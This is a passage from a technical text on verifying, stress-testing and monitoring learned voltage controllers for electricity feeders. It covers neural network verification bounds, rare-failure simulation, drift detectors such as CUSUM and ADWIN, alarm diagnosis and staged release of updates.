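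Later work checked networks that choose generator outputs. Optimal power flow is the calculation that finds the cheapest outputs that meet demand within the grid's limits, and a trained network can approximate it much faster than a conventional solver. Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, used a simplified form that ignores voltage. They compared the worst line overload in 100,000 sampled cases with the exact worst case over the same range of demands:

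| Grid | Worst overload in the samples (MW) | Proven worst overload (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 buses | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| 57 buses | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 118 buses | 15.6 | 510.8 |
| 162 buses | 180.0 | 974.1 |
| 300 buses | 692.7 | 3,449.3 |

Each figure is an average over five trained networks. Because the solver found exact answers, the large overloads would occur under some combination of demands. On the 118-bus grid, sampling found only about 3% of the worst overload. On the 57-bus grid, the result proves that no demand in the range can overload a line.

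Venzke and colleagues trained neural networks on loads from 60 to 100% of their maximum and found the worst errors at the edges of that range. On the three grids where they tested the same networks only on loads from 68 to 92%, the worst-case error was less than a fifth of the original. An owner can apply this by training the controller on a wider range of loads than it will be allowed to operate in.

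Full optimal power flow includes voltage and is nonlinear, which makes exact solutions much harder to find. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (2023) adapted faster branch-and-bound tools to power-system problems, partly by checking many limits at once. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, then extended verification to grids with up to 793 buses. Their largest network had three layers of 250 neurons. They also trained a second set of networks with a penalty on the worst violation that bound propagation could not rule out. The table gives violations of the voltage limits, in per unit, for networks that predict every voltage on the grid:

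| Grid | Ordinary training: worst in 5,000 test cases | Ordinary training: proven bound | With penalty: worst in 5,000 test cases | With penalty: proven bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0.00 | 3.44 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| 118 buses | 0.03 | 1.32 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| 300 buses | 0.13 | 2.73 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| 793 buses | 0.01 | 53.0 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

A bound of 53 per unit means only that the tool could not, within its five-minute limit, rule out the network choosing 53 times the normal voltage. The bounds for these networks stayed large even when Giraud and colleagues shrank the demand range to almost nothing, which also suggests that much of the remaining 0.35 comes from approximation. Even so, 0.35 is seven times the deviation the example feeder allows, so nobody could use it to approve a voltage controller.

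On the 793-bus grid, the penalty also lengthened training by 42% and made the network's solution match the reactive demand at individual loads less well (72.0% instead of 81.7%). The proofs cover every combination of loads within the range, including combinations that may never occur, such as neighbouring streets at opposite extremes. Excluding impossible combinations would tighten the bounds, but the owner would have to justify each exclusion.

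Some limits may be impossible to meet exactly. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes an optimal power flow problem in which tools check whether the worst violation stays within a tolerance. For a feeder, the owner should base that tolerance on the margin to the relay threshold, not on what the tool can prove.

Metamorphic testing is a much faster check. It changes an input in a way that should not change the correct answer. On the feeder, an engineer could renumber the inverters and see whether their total output stays the same. *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence* (2026) applied such tests to several learned power-flow models. Passing these tests proves little, but they can find a failure in seconds without a reference solution.

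### Proofs that cover more than one action

The networks in these studies compute a single operating point. But a controller's action changes the voltage, which changes its next action, so a proof about the network alone is not enough to verify the controller. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) identifies this feedback as the main difference between verifying a policy and verifying an ordinary network.

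A bound on the next state can be extended over many steps by using each bound as the starting range for the next step. *Smart Grid Security* (2024) describes a related check on a network trained to defend a grid against attacks, comparing the range of possible outputs with a frequency band of 58 to 62 Hz. Over many steps, however, the approximation errors accumulate. On the feeder with two neurons, interval arithmetic bounds the error at 0.10 after one step, 0.19 after two and 0.35 after three, while the true error never exceeds 0.02 after the first step. *Vancomycert* (2026), a study of automated drug delivery, notes that this limits how many steps such tools can handle.

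Invariance, introduced in the section on safety filters, avoids this problem. The bound of 0.03 shows that if the voltages start in the safe set, the policy keeps them there at the next step. The same proof then applies at every later step, as long as the readings are fresh, the inverters have spare capacity, and X and w stay within their assumed ranges. Li and colleagues show how to check Lyapunov conditions with the same tool.

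Verification remains difficult for larger systems. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) proposes a method that analyses the neural network and the equipment together, and reports significant improvements. It also states that the best existing solvers cannot yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear behaviour found in autonomous systems. A utility can reasonably ask for a proof today if it has a small policy and a simple feeder model, but it probably cannot get one for a large neural network on a regional grid.

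An adaptive controller would need a new proof after every update. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2024) speeds this up by reusing parts of the previous verification, since successive versions usually differ only slightly. Alternatively, a single proof can cover every parameter value that the learning algorithm may choose, as in the calculation for gains between 0.5 and 2.25. Such a proof is easy for one gain but much harder for thousands of weights.

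### What a record without failures proves

When proof is out of reach, owners often point to a long period of safe operation. Suppose that failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, independently of each other. The chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). This falls to 5% when λn is about 3, so after n hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about

3/n failures per hour.

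To show that a controller fails at most once in a million hours, an owner needs 3 million hours without a failure, or about 342 years. A single failure during that time would raise the requirement to about 541 years. The Darmstadt trial lasted three days, and three days without a failure cannot rule out a rate of one failure a day.

Running the same version on 342 feeders would collect the hours in one year, but they would count in full only if failures on different feeders were independent. One storm could affect all the feeders on the same night. The test conditions also have to resemble those in which the controller will be used, and a mild year provides almost no evidence about severe cold.

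An event that occurs on average once in 20 years has a chance of e^(−10/20), or about 61%, of being absent from ten years of records. A ten-year archive will therefore probably lack some of the events that matter most.

Updates make the problem worse because a version that runs for only one day before the next retraining can show, even without a failure, only that its failure rate is below three a day. The old version's record is still useful, but only for situations in which the new version acts the same way. Suppose the old version ran for 10,000 hours without a failure, which bounds its failure rate at one in about 3,300 hours. Replaying the data shows that the new version would have acted differently in 100 of those hours. The old record can't rule out that every one of those new actions would cause a failure, which would make the rate one in 100 hours.

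The engineer can still use the comparison to decide where to test. Most of the simulation time should go to those 100 hours. The new version should then run for a period in shadow mode, where it receives live data but does not act. The old record also cannot show what would happen after the first changed action, because the grid would have been in a different state from then on.

Simulation can provide far more test hours than real operation. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes methods that treat a learned controller as a black box and use simulated runs to show that it stays safe with high probability for a fixed time. If 3 million independent runs produce no failure, the chance of failure per run is below one in a million, with 95% confidence. This bound applies to the real grid only as far as the simulator matches it.

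### Simulating rare failures

*Probabilistic Reachability Analysis of Multi-scale Voltage Dynamics Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims to calculate the probability that the voltage stays within a safe set for a given time. For a failure with a small probability p, plain sampling needs about 1/(p × 0.1²) runs for a standard error of 10% of p. If p is one in a million, that is 100 million runs, which would take a single processor 190 years at one minute per run.

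A suitable failure comes from the earlier feeder example, where a gain of 2.4 on the longer route was stable but could let the voltage leave the safe set when disturbances alternated in sign. With this gain, each step multiplies the error by −0.92. Suppose the disturbances are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.004, and there is no cap or safety filter. After 100 steps (about eight hours), the voltage has about a one-in-a-million chance of being outside the safe set.

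Importance sampling makes the failure common in the simulation and then corrects for the change. In this example, the engineer adds an alternating push to the disturbances, growing to 0.0077 at the last step, so that about half of the runs end above 1.05. The engineer then weights each failure by its probability under the real disturbances divided by its probability under the altered ones. About 560 runs give a standard error of 10%.

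It is hard to know which way to push the runs. The voltage is just as likely to end below 0.95, but the altered runs almost never end there, so the estimate is about half the true value even though its calculated error is still 10%. Splitting the runs between the two directions corrects the estimate in this example. But on a real grid, the engineer may not know that a second kind of failure exists, and it could be much more likely than the first.

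Subset simulation does not need a direction. It divides one rare event into a series of more common ones:

1. Simulate a few thousand runs and keep the 10% that end furthest from 1.00.
2. Make small random changes to the disturbances in those runs, and keep only the changed runs that end at least as far out as the threshold for that 10%.
3. From this new set, again keep the worst 10%, and repeat until they lie outside the safe set.

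On the feeder, the thresholds are errors of about 0.017, 0.026, 0.034, 0.040, 0.045 and 0.050. The probability of reaching each threshold, given that the one before has been reached, is about one tenth. Multiplying the six probabilities gives a one in a million chance of reaching the last threshold. Estimating this with a standard error of 10% takes at least 30,000 runs. It usually takes more, because the changed runs resemble the ones they came from.

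The result depends on how the engineer ranks the runs. If a run that leads to failure looks harmless until the last moment, it is discarded in the first step. One minute before the Iberian blackout, the 400 kV voltage was within its limits, so a ranking based on voltage alone could have dropped that sequence early. A ranking that includes the remaining reactive power would have been more likely to keep it.

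Adaptive stress testing searches for a failure instead of estimating its probability. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) trains a second learning program to choose disturbances that make the tested system fail. The program earns a higher reward for causing a failure and for using likely disturbances, so it looks for the most likely path to failure. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that the simulator can be a black box if it reports how likely each step was and whether a failure occurred. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) applies the method to software that predicts an aircraft's path. When a run ends without a failure, the study subtracts the distance by which the run missed one from the reward, which guides the search towards failure.

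On the feeder, a successful search would find the same alternating pattern of disturbances that importance sampling needs for its direction. The largest disturbance in the pattern is less than two standard deviations, whereas causing the breach with one jump from 1.00 would take 12.5. An engineer seeing this pattern would recognise an oscillation and lower the gain, which is more useful than knowing the probability.

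No fixed number of runs guarantees that the search will find a failure. It may return many variants of one failure and miss others, and if it finds nothing, it may only have been too short. Searching for near misses as well helps, and the definition of failure in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) allows for them. On the feeder, the search could look for any voltage outside 0.96 to 1.04. The method has been used mainly on aircraft and self-driving cars, so a utility would be among the first to rely on it for a grid controller.

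### A precise answer from an incomplete simulator

The estimate of one in a million assumes the feeder's disturbances are independent. Suppose a factory on the line has a machine that alternately runs and stops for five minutes at a time, moving the voltage by 0.005 with each change. These disturbances alternate in step with the controller, so the error grows towards 0.0625 and leaves the safe set after 20 steps, or 100 minutes.

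With the machine running, a breach is almost certain on any working day. The simulator would still estimate the probability at one in a million, because it contains no such machine. Increasing the number of runs from 100 million to 10 billion would reduce the standard error from 10% to 1%, but would not bring the estimate closer to the true probability. Faster sampling methods would not help, since they all draw disturbances from the same wrong model.

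Doubt about the simulator usually matters more than sampling error. If engineers think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the simulator omits something that would make the controller fail, that chance is a thousand times larger than the calculated failure probability of 1 in a million. Their time would be better spent comparing the simulator with recorded disturbances and checking what equipment is connected to the line than reducing sampling error. A simulator that draws Texas's plant outages independently has the same flaw on a larger scale, because it omits the correlation between them.

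Any probability in a release report should therefore come with a list of the failure mechanisms that the simulator models and those it omits. For the feeder, the omitted mechanisms might include cycling loads, late messages and other controllers on the same line. Adding a mechanism to the simulator can change the estimated probability by many orders of magnitude, so a reviewer should read the list before the estimate.

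### Tests with real hardware

Hardware-in-the-loop testing can reveal some of the mechanisms that software-only simulation misses. Engineers connect the actual control computer, and sometimes real inverters, to a simulator that calculates the grid's response in real time. This tests the real processor, clocks, communication links and built-in software, and a fault can damage only the test bench. Sandia's team did this before its field test in Texas.

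For example, a version with a gain of 2 passes every software test, however often the engineers run them, because the tests deliver each reading instantly. On the bench, the meter's message arrives just after the controller has acted, so every correction uses the previous reading. On the longer route, this delay makes a gain of 2 unstable, as the section on learning rules showed, and the engineers see a growing oscillation.

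The bench is a good place to delay and drop messages, restart the controller halfway through an action, set its clock wrong, and disconnect a meter while the fallback is taking over. Engineers also need to send an adaptive controller an update during a disturbance and check that it never runs with a mix of old and new parameters.

Because real devices run at their normal speed, one bench can complete only about 1,050 of the eight-hour runs in a year. Even if none failed, the bound on the failure probability would be about 3 in 1,000 per run. The bench is therefore far too slow for estimating the probability of rare failures, but it is useful for finding mechanisms to add to the faster simulator. It also simulates the rest of the grid, so its runs would leave out the factory's machine unless someone had included it in the simulation.

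### Inventing extreme scenarios

Engineers can also invent situations that the controller must survive, without estimating how likely they are. The easiest way is to scale up a past event, but combining events that have so far occurred separately often reveals more, as the tests in the section on extreme weather showed.

Another way is to start from the breach and work backwards. On the feeder, the voltage falls below 0.95 whenever demand in megawatts exceeds the available reactive power in megavars by more than 2.5. With all the inverters working, this happens only when demand is above 8.5 MW, which is outside the operating domain. If half of them are out of service, a demand just above 5.5 MW is enough, and that is within the domain. The operating domain therefore needs a condition on the number of working inverters, and finding this required no simulation.

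Operators often know which situations worry them, even if they cannot describe a whole sequence of events. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) uses critical states named by experts to guide adaptive stress testing. For the feeder, an operator might name the hour after a storm, when crews are switching lines and half the customers are reconnecting. The search program can then look for disturbances that lead from that state to a breach.

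Generative models trained on past weather and demand can produce thousands of simulated days for testing. Most will resemble the past, and a model trained on ten years of data may never produce an event that those years lacked. Some days may also be physically impossible, such as one with full solar output after sunset. Engineers need to check the days against physical limits and add the severe cases themselves.

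When a version fails an invented scenario, the owner can change the controller or exclude the scenario from the operating domain. Exclusion is acceptable only if instruments can detect the situation in time for the fallback to take over, and if the fallback passes the test. Otherwise the failure can still occur on the feeder, even though the report no longer includes it.

A fixed list of scenarios becomes less useful as a test if the training team keeps adjusting the controller until it passes them. With nightly retraining, this can happen within weeks without anyone intending it. A separate team should withhold some scenarios from the training team and replace them once their results have influenced the training.

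## Detecting drift during operation

A version of a controller can pass every test before release and still become unsafe months later, because the grid has changed or the controller has kept learning. Drift detectors compare recent data with data from a reference period and raise an alarm when the difference is too large to be chance. The statistical methods they use are mostly decades old. The difficulties in using them on a grid are false alarms, the delay before a true alarm, and finding what caused it.

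### What to monitor

The feeder's owner could record five signals, each of which has a blind spot:

| Signal | On the feeder | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Demand, temperature and switch positions | Concept drift, because familiar inputs may now have different effects |
| Prediction errors | Measured demand minus forecast demand | Two errors that cancel each other |
| Model residuals | Measured voltage minus the voltage predicted after the last action | A wrong X, as long as the actions are small |
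| Filter interventions | Share of proposed actions that the safety filter changes | Mistakes that the filter's model shares with the controller's |
| Constraint margins | Distance from the voltage to its limits, and unused inverter capacity | Problems that appear only in conditions that have not yet occurred |

An adaptive controller's own parameters provide a sixth signal. In the Indiana house, requiring the solar heating parameter to be non-negative would have caught the faulty model without any statistics.

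Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, held seven focus groups with 37 people who run machine-learning models in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. Six groups tracked their models' predictions, five tracked the inputs, four tracked how often the system intervened, and four tracked the outcomes. The measures they reported include nothing like a constraint margin, so a utility that buys a general monitoring product will probably have to add one.

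Explanations of which inputs drove a prediction are a poor substitute for these signals. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026) found in *FMMO* that such explanations can stay the same while a model's reliability collapses.

### Comparing two batches of data

Two-sample tests are a common way to detect a change in the inputs. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of readings below each level in two batches and finds the largest gap. If net demand on the feeder was below 1 MW in 20% of the hours last July and in 45% of the hours in the first week of this July, the gap at that level is 25 percentage points. With 744 hours in one batch and 168 in the other, the test raises an alarm at about 12 points.

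That threshold is valid only if the hourly readings are independent, but the 168 hours in a sunny week are similar to one another. If each day counts as only one independent reading, the threshold rises to about 57 points, and a gap of 25 is within normal variation.

Testing many inputs adds false alarms. A test at the usual 5% level has a 1 in 20 chance of a false alarm. With 14 independent inputs, each tested once a day, at least one false alarm occurs on about half of all days. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) reviews 94 studies of monitoring and reports that two-sample tests raise too many alarms when nobody has encoded what normal variation looks like.

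Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, ran five detectors for 30 simulated days on census data that did not drift. The population stability index, which sorts values into ten bins and compares the share in each, raised a false alarm on all 30 days with 50 samples a day, on 12 days with 150, and on fewer than two with 200. Hourly readings from the feeder give only 24 samples a day. Another method, maximum mean discrepancy, almost never raised a false alarm, but it missed nearly all the drift that Singh added in a second experiment.

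The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did best, with false alarms on fewer than 0.5 days a month on average. That is suspiciously low, since testing even a single input at the 5% level should give about 1.5. Census data contain many tied values, which make the test less likely to raise an alarm, so a utility shouldn't expect the same result from continuous measurements. Singh's tables show identical false-alarm counts with and without a stricter threshold for multiple tests, although Singh concludes that the threshold reduced them.

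### Adding up small errors

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, suits small changes that persist. Let z be the model residual divided by its usual standard deviation. The chart keeps a running sum that starts at zero:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − c).

A CUSUM chart raises an alarm when its cumulative sum S exceeds a threshold h. The allowance c pulls the sum back towards zero when there is no shift. A second sum detects downward shifts. According to Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, the best allowance is half the shift the engineer wants to detect, so c = 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation.

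With a threshold of 5, the delay is easy to estimate. After a shift of one standard deviation, each step adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 on average, so the sum needs about ten steps to reach 5. Without a shift, chance alone will eventually push the sum over the threshold. The average number of steps between such false alarms is approximately

(e^(2c(h + 1.166)) − 2c(h + 1.166) − 1) / 2c²,

which comes to 938. Published tables from the software company SAS give 931 steps between false alarms and a delay of 10.4 steps.

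At five minutes a step, this means a false alarm every 3.3 days for each signal, so a utility that watches 200 independent signals will have one every 23 minutes. If an engineer needs 20 minutes to investigate each alarm, the false ones take up more than 20 hours a day. If there are four real drifts a year, only about one alarm in 5,600 is real. Watching for downward shifts as well doubles the number of false alarms.

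The same formulas show what a higher threshold would cost:

| Threshold h | False alarms, one signal | False alarms, 200 signals | Delay for a shift of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Every 1.2 days | Every 8 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 5 | Every 3.3 days | Every 23 minutes | 52 minutes |
| 6 | Every 8.9 days | Every 64 minutes | 62 minutes |
| 12.5 | Every 16 years | Once a month | 2.1 hours |

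Raising the threshold from 5 to 12.5 reduces false alarms from more than 60 a day to one a month and adds only 75 minutes to the detection delay. The extra delay is well worth accepting when the drift comes from rooftop solar that spreads over months. These figures assume that residuals are normally distributed. Real residuals have more extreme values, so an owner should check the false-alarm rate on recorded data before relying on it.

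No threshold makes the chart fast enough to replace the safety filter. With a gain of 3 on the longer route, the unstable feeder leaves its limits in 15 minutes, while the chart takes 52 minutes to detect a shift of one standard deviation. A change this severe raises the alarm sooner. If disturbances have a standard deviation of 0.004, as in the previous section, the first prediction is off by six standard deviations, which immediately exceeds the threshold. The fallback then has five minutes to take over, so the handover has to be automatic.

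A simpler rule, which engineers often run alongside the CUSUM, raises an alarm whenever a single reading is more than three standard deviations above normal. *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts* (Maghsoodloo, 2013) gives 741 steps between false alarms for this rule, so it raises them slightly more often than the CUSUM. The simpler rule detects large jumps immediately but takes 44 steps, or almost four hours, to detect a shift of one standard deviation.

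Both can miss oscillations. If the residual alternates between plus and minus two standard deviations, the upward sum repeatedly rises to 1.5 and resets to zero. A controller whose gain is too high for the longer route produces this kind of alternation. Bourazas describes another version of the chart that adds up squared residuals, so errors of opposite sign don't cancel.

The false alarm rate also depends on which signal the chart monitors. Bourazas calculates that if each reading carries over half of the previous deviation, a chart designed for 200 steps between false alarms has one every 38. The feeder voltage behaves this way on the normal route with a gain of 1.25, because each step multiplies the error by 1 − 1.25 × 0.4 = 0.5. Monitoring the residual v(t+1) − v(t) − Xu(t) instead avoids this problem, because the residual contains only the new disturbance when the model is right.

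### Letting the data set the window

A two-sample test needs someone to decide how much recent data to compare. A short batch misses small changes, and a long one reacts slowly. ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Bifet and Gavaldà published in 2007, chooses the length itself. It keeps a window of recent values, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and splits it at different points into an older part with n₀ values and a newer part with n₁. If the two averages differ by more than

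√( ln(4n/δ) / 2m ), where n = n₀ + n₁ and m = n₀n₁/n,

it discards the older part and reports a change. The setting δ limits the chance of a false alarm at each step.

Suppose the feeder's record contains a 1 whenever the voltage prediction is off by more than 0.01, and a 0 otherwise. After 300 steps with 10% misses, the rate jumps to 40%. With δ = 0.002, ADWIN needs about 100 more steps to report this, or more than eight hours. It is slow because it assumes very little about the data. In return, the window that remains after an alarm holds mostly data from the new conditions, which is useful for retraining. (The next section covers when to retrain.)

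### Forecast intervals that widen after a miss

A forecast can also carry a warning of its own uncertainty. A 90% interval should contain the actual demand 90% of the time. Conformal prediction builds such an interval from the size of recent errors, and the adaptive version, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, keeps correcting it. At each step the interval is wide enough to cover a share 1 − α of recent errors, and α then changes by

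αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + η(0.10 − missₜ),

where missₜ is 1 if the demand fell outside the interval and 0 if it did not. With η = 0.005, a miss lowers α by 0.0045 and widens the next interval, while a hit raises α by 0.0005 and narrows it slightly. Gibbs and Candès proved that the share of misses approaches 10% in the long run however the data drift.

But the guarantee applies to average coverage. A year has 8,760 hours, so 90% coverage allows 876 misses. A forecast could miss all 168 hours of a storm week and still have 90% coverage for the year.

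The adaptive rule prevents a run of misses that long. With η = 0.005, 23 misses in a row push α below zero, and the interval becomes infinitely wide. It then contains any possible demand, which keeps the average correct but gives the controller no information. With η = 0.0005, reaching that point would take more than 220 misses in a row, so the forecast could be wrong throughout the storm. Zaffran and colleagues (2022), who tested the method on French electricity prices, combine several values of η to avoid depending on one.

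The interval is still useful as a trigger. In the first section's example, a forecast error of more than 2.5 MW took the voltage out of the safe set, so the owner can hand control to the fallback whenever the interval extends more than 2.5 MW from the forecast. Coverage reports should list storms, cold spells and holidays separately, because averaging them with ordinary hours can hide poor coverage during these events.

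### How detectors have performed

Energy-sector studies of drift mostly concern forecasts. Bayram and colleagues (2023), for example, built a demand forecaster that adapts to drift without a fixed alarm threshold. These studies offer little evidence about controllers because forecasts, unlike controllers, do not change the voltage. The clearest accounts of what goes wrong come from other industries.

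A detector can fail by never raising an alarm. *AdaptLSTM* (2026), a study of forecasting demand for cloud computing, documents several mistakes that can cause this. The first rule required the average error to rise by one standard deviation, about 0.03, but drift typically raised it by only 0.005. Another setting required a 30% rise, which the drift rarely caused. Idle periods in the training data also inflated the reference errors calculated from it. An operator who sees no alarms can't tell whether the detector has these faults or the grid has no drift. Before relying on a detector, the feeder's owner should add a known change to recorded data, such as 0.5 MW of extra demand, and check that the alarm goes off.

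Some detectors can miss drift because they go inactive after an alarm. Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues (2025), in *Prepared for the Unknown*, tested a detector on 16 records of processor and memory use from servers at the bank ING. Retraining only after an alarm cut the number of retrainings by 50 to 67% compared with a monthly schedule, and in 15 records the forecast error changed by less than 7% either way. In the remaining record, the error was 19% higher. That machine's load had short, sudden changes, and the detector probably missed some of them while it was collecting new reference data after an alarm. This would be a serious weakness on a grid, where one storm often follows another. The researchers also warn that missing readings can look like drift.

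Combining detectors can reduce false alarms. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes a system for supply-chain forecasts that raises an alarm when at least three of four detectors agree. The system caught 98% of drifts, with a false-positive rate of 3% and a median delay of five days. If the 3% applies to each check, a daily check gives about one false alarm a month, but a check every five minutes gives almost nine a day. A five-day delay is also far too long for detecting a voltage fault.

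Reported scores depend on how a test counts detections. In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026), an alarm is a true detection only if it comes within a set maximum delay after the drift begins. Further alarms in that period count as repeats, and any others are false. A utility should base the maximum delay on its equipment. For the unstable feeder, that means less than 15 minutes. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) points out that the average detection time leaves out missed drifts. A detector that catches only one drift in ten, but does so within a minute, therefore has an average detection time of no more than a minute.

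### When the controller shapes the data

A feedback controller hides the effects of drift by correcting them. Suppose demand on the feeder starts at 2 MW and grows by 0.5 MW a month. The controller adds 0.5 megavars each month and holds the voltage at 1.00. After eight months the inverters reach their limit of 6 megavars, and five months later the voltage is at 0.95 and about to leave the safe set. A detector that monitors only the voltage would find nothing for the first eight months, while the reactive power *q* shows the trend from the start. For a heating controller, engineers should likewise monitor the heat supplied as well as the room temperature.

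The controller's own updates can also set off the alarm. If an update raises the gain from 0.5 to 2 on the normal route, the voltage follows its target more closely, and the spread of the readings falls by 39%. A two-sample test on the voltage would then report drift even though the grid has not changed. Taking a new reference after every update would stop these alarms but would hide slow drift. If demand grows by 0.02 MW a night, the change from one night to the next is too small to notice, but it adds up to 7.3 MW in a year. It is better to monitor residuals, which do not depend on the gain, and to keep one reference from the last version that engineers fully tested.

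The feeder's voltage prediction can be checked after five minutes, but a forecast of noon demand can be checked only once a day. A CUSUM on that forecast takes about ten days to detect a shift of one standard deviation. If the model is retrained nightly, about ten versions will have been used by then, and the alarm does not show which one was at fault.

Other outcomes are never observed. Participants in Leest and colleagues' focus groups described systems whose interventions removed the evidence needed to check them. When the feeder's safety filter blocks an action, nobody learns whether it would have broken a limit. Small corrections also reveal little about X, so the occasional test actions suggested earlier are useful here and after an alarm.

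### Finding the cause of an alarm

A drift alarm may come from lasting drift, a rare event, a faulty sensor or an attack. These can produce identical data at first but need different responses. For example, the controller should learn from lasting drift but ignore readings from a faulty sensor.

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, measured how assuming the wrong cause of drift affects estimates of a model's accuracy. Their model predicted which customers of a music-streaming service would cancel. One estimation method assumes that the customers themselves have changed. When they had, its estimate was off by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. When a data fault had instead replaced half of the activity records with zeros, the estimate was off by 0.16, worse than assuming no change (0.09). The feeder could have the same fault if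 half of the smart meters stopped reporting and the software filled the gaps with zeros. Demand would appear to fall, much as it does when households install solar panels.

For the feeder, a sensible order of work is:

1. Stop parameter updates and keep the new data out of training. If the voltage is near a limit or the readings are in doubt, switch to the fallback.
2. Find out when the change began. For a CUSUM, the best estimate is just after the sum was last at zero. Compare that time with the records of software updates, switching, maintenance and missing data.
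3. Compare the suspect reading with other meters and with the feeder equation.
4. Add 1 megavar, wait for the next reading, and then remove it.
5. Check the weather, neighbouring feeders and new customer connections.
6. If the readings are real, wait to see whether the change lasts.

The CUSUM also gives the size of the change. Maghsoodloo quotes a textbook formula that divides the final sum by the number of steps since it was last at zero, then adds the allowance. If the allowance is 0.5 and the sum reaches 5.2 after ten steps, the shift is 0.52 + 0.5, or about one standard deviation.

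The fourth step uses the set-based learning from the section on learning rules. With X between 0.4 and 0.8 and disturbances of up to 0.01, adding 1 megavar (u = 0.05) should raise the voltage by 0.01 to 0.05. X would have to be 0.2 or less if the reading does not move, and at least 1.0 if it rises by 0.06. Both values are outside the allowed range, so something other than ordinary drift is happening.

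A voltage reading that does not change when a megavar is added suggests a stuck meter, a lost command or falsified data. A rise of 0.06 could mean an unknown supply route or an unusually large disturbance, and removing the megavar helps to distinguish them. If the cause is a route with an X of 1.2, the voltage falls by 0.06. If X is 0.8 and a storm is raising the voltage by 0.02 at each step, the voltage falls by only 0.02.

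The table applies these checks to one alarm. Demand was 2 MW, the inverters were supplying 2 megavars, and the voltage reading has just dropped from 1.00 to 0.94.

| Check | Lasting drift: a new factory adds 3 MW | Rare event: a neighbour's customers add 3 MW for a day | Sensor fault: the voltage meter sticks at 0.94 | Attack: someone falsifies both meters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand reading | 5 MW | 5 MW | 2 MW | 5 MW |
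| Voltage from the feeder equation | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Voltage measured by the inverters | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reading after adding 1 megavar | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.96, if the attacker imitates the feeder |
| Other records | A new connection | Switching after a storm | Nothing unusual | Perhaps unusual logins or changed settings |
| Demand reading the next day | 5 MW | 2 MW | 2 MW | Whatever the attacker chooses |

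The first two cases have identical measurements until the next day, so only the records can distinguish them sooner. Leest and colleagues' review of 94 studies makes a similar point about monitoring in general, which is that input statistics often cannot identify a cause without information about events outside the model.

Only the comparison with the inverters' own measurements detects a careful attacker, and even that fails if the attacker controls the inverters. Statistical checks alone therefore cannot rule out an attack. Readings that agree with each other but not with an independent meter should go to the security team, as should faults in several devices at once. Staff can easily mistake an attack for an ordinary fault, as they did at the second Polish heat plant.

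Operators cannot tell a rare event from lasting drift by waiting a fixed time, because a rare event can look permanent for weeks, as the French lockdown did for 55 days. On the feeder, waiting does little harm, because a fallback with a gain of 1 keeps the voltage within its limits on both routes. Where the fallback wastes fuel or leaves a building uncomfortable, staff will want to resume learning early, so the owner should decide before the first alarm who may restart learning and what evidence they need.

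## Releasing, freezing and rolling back updates

A drift alarm shows that the data have changed, but not that a new version of the controller would do better. *Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting* (2026) makes this distinction for forecasting models. The owner has to make several decisions between the alarm and any change to the controller, and a mistake in any of them may not affect the voltage for months.

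### From an alarm to a new version

| Step | What the owner decides | Sign that it has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Which readings, actions, settings and versions to save | Engineers cannot reproduce an action from last week |
| Diagnose | Whether the cause is drift, a rare event, a faulty sensor or an attack | The same alarm returns after the repair |
| Decide whether to learn | Learn, wait, or correct a setting by hand | Parameters swing back and forth from one update to the next |
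| Retrain | Which data to use and which version to start from | Errors fall on recent days and rise on old ones |
| Run the release tests | Pass or fail, against limits fixed beforehand | Someone relaxes a limit so that a version can pass |
| Run in shadow mode | How long to run, and which differences to investigate | The safety filter would reject more of the new version's actions than the old one's |
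| Release to a few feeders | Which feeders go first | Voltage margins shrink compared with feeders on the old version |
| Widen | How many feeders to add, and how long to wait | Alarms come from feeders unlike the first ones |
| Keep a version to restore | Which version, and who may restore it | A rehearsal fails or takes too long |

The record has to cover everything that affects an action, including how the software scales its inputs and outputs. In the feeder example, the units changed partway through from megavars to multiples of 20 megavars. If engineers restored a version from before that change without its original scaling, an output meant to request 1 megavar would instead request 20, which is more than three times the inverters' rating.

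It is often best for the model not to learn from a change. If the utility has replaced a cable, an engineer can enter the new value by hand, and a stuck meter needs repair. When learning is the right response, the model first needs enough new data. In the study of ING's servers, Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues found that one retraining soon after a sudden change probably had too little new data for the model to learn the new pattern. They also decided not to retrain as soon as an alarm went off, because outside working hours nobody would be there to check the new model before its release.

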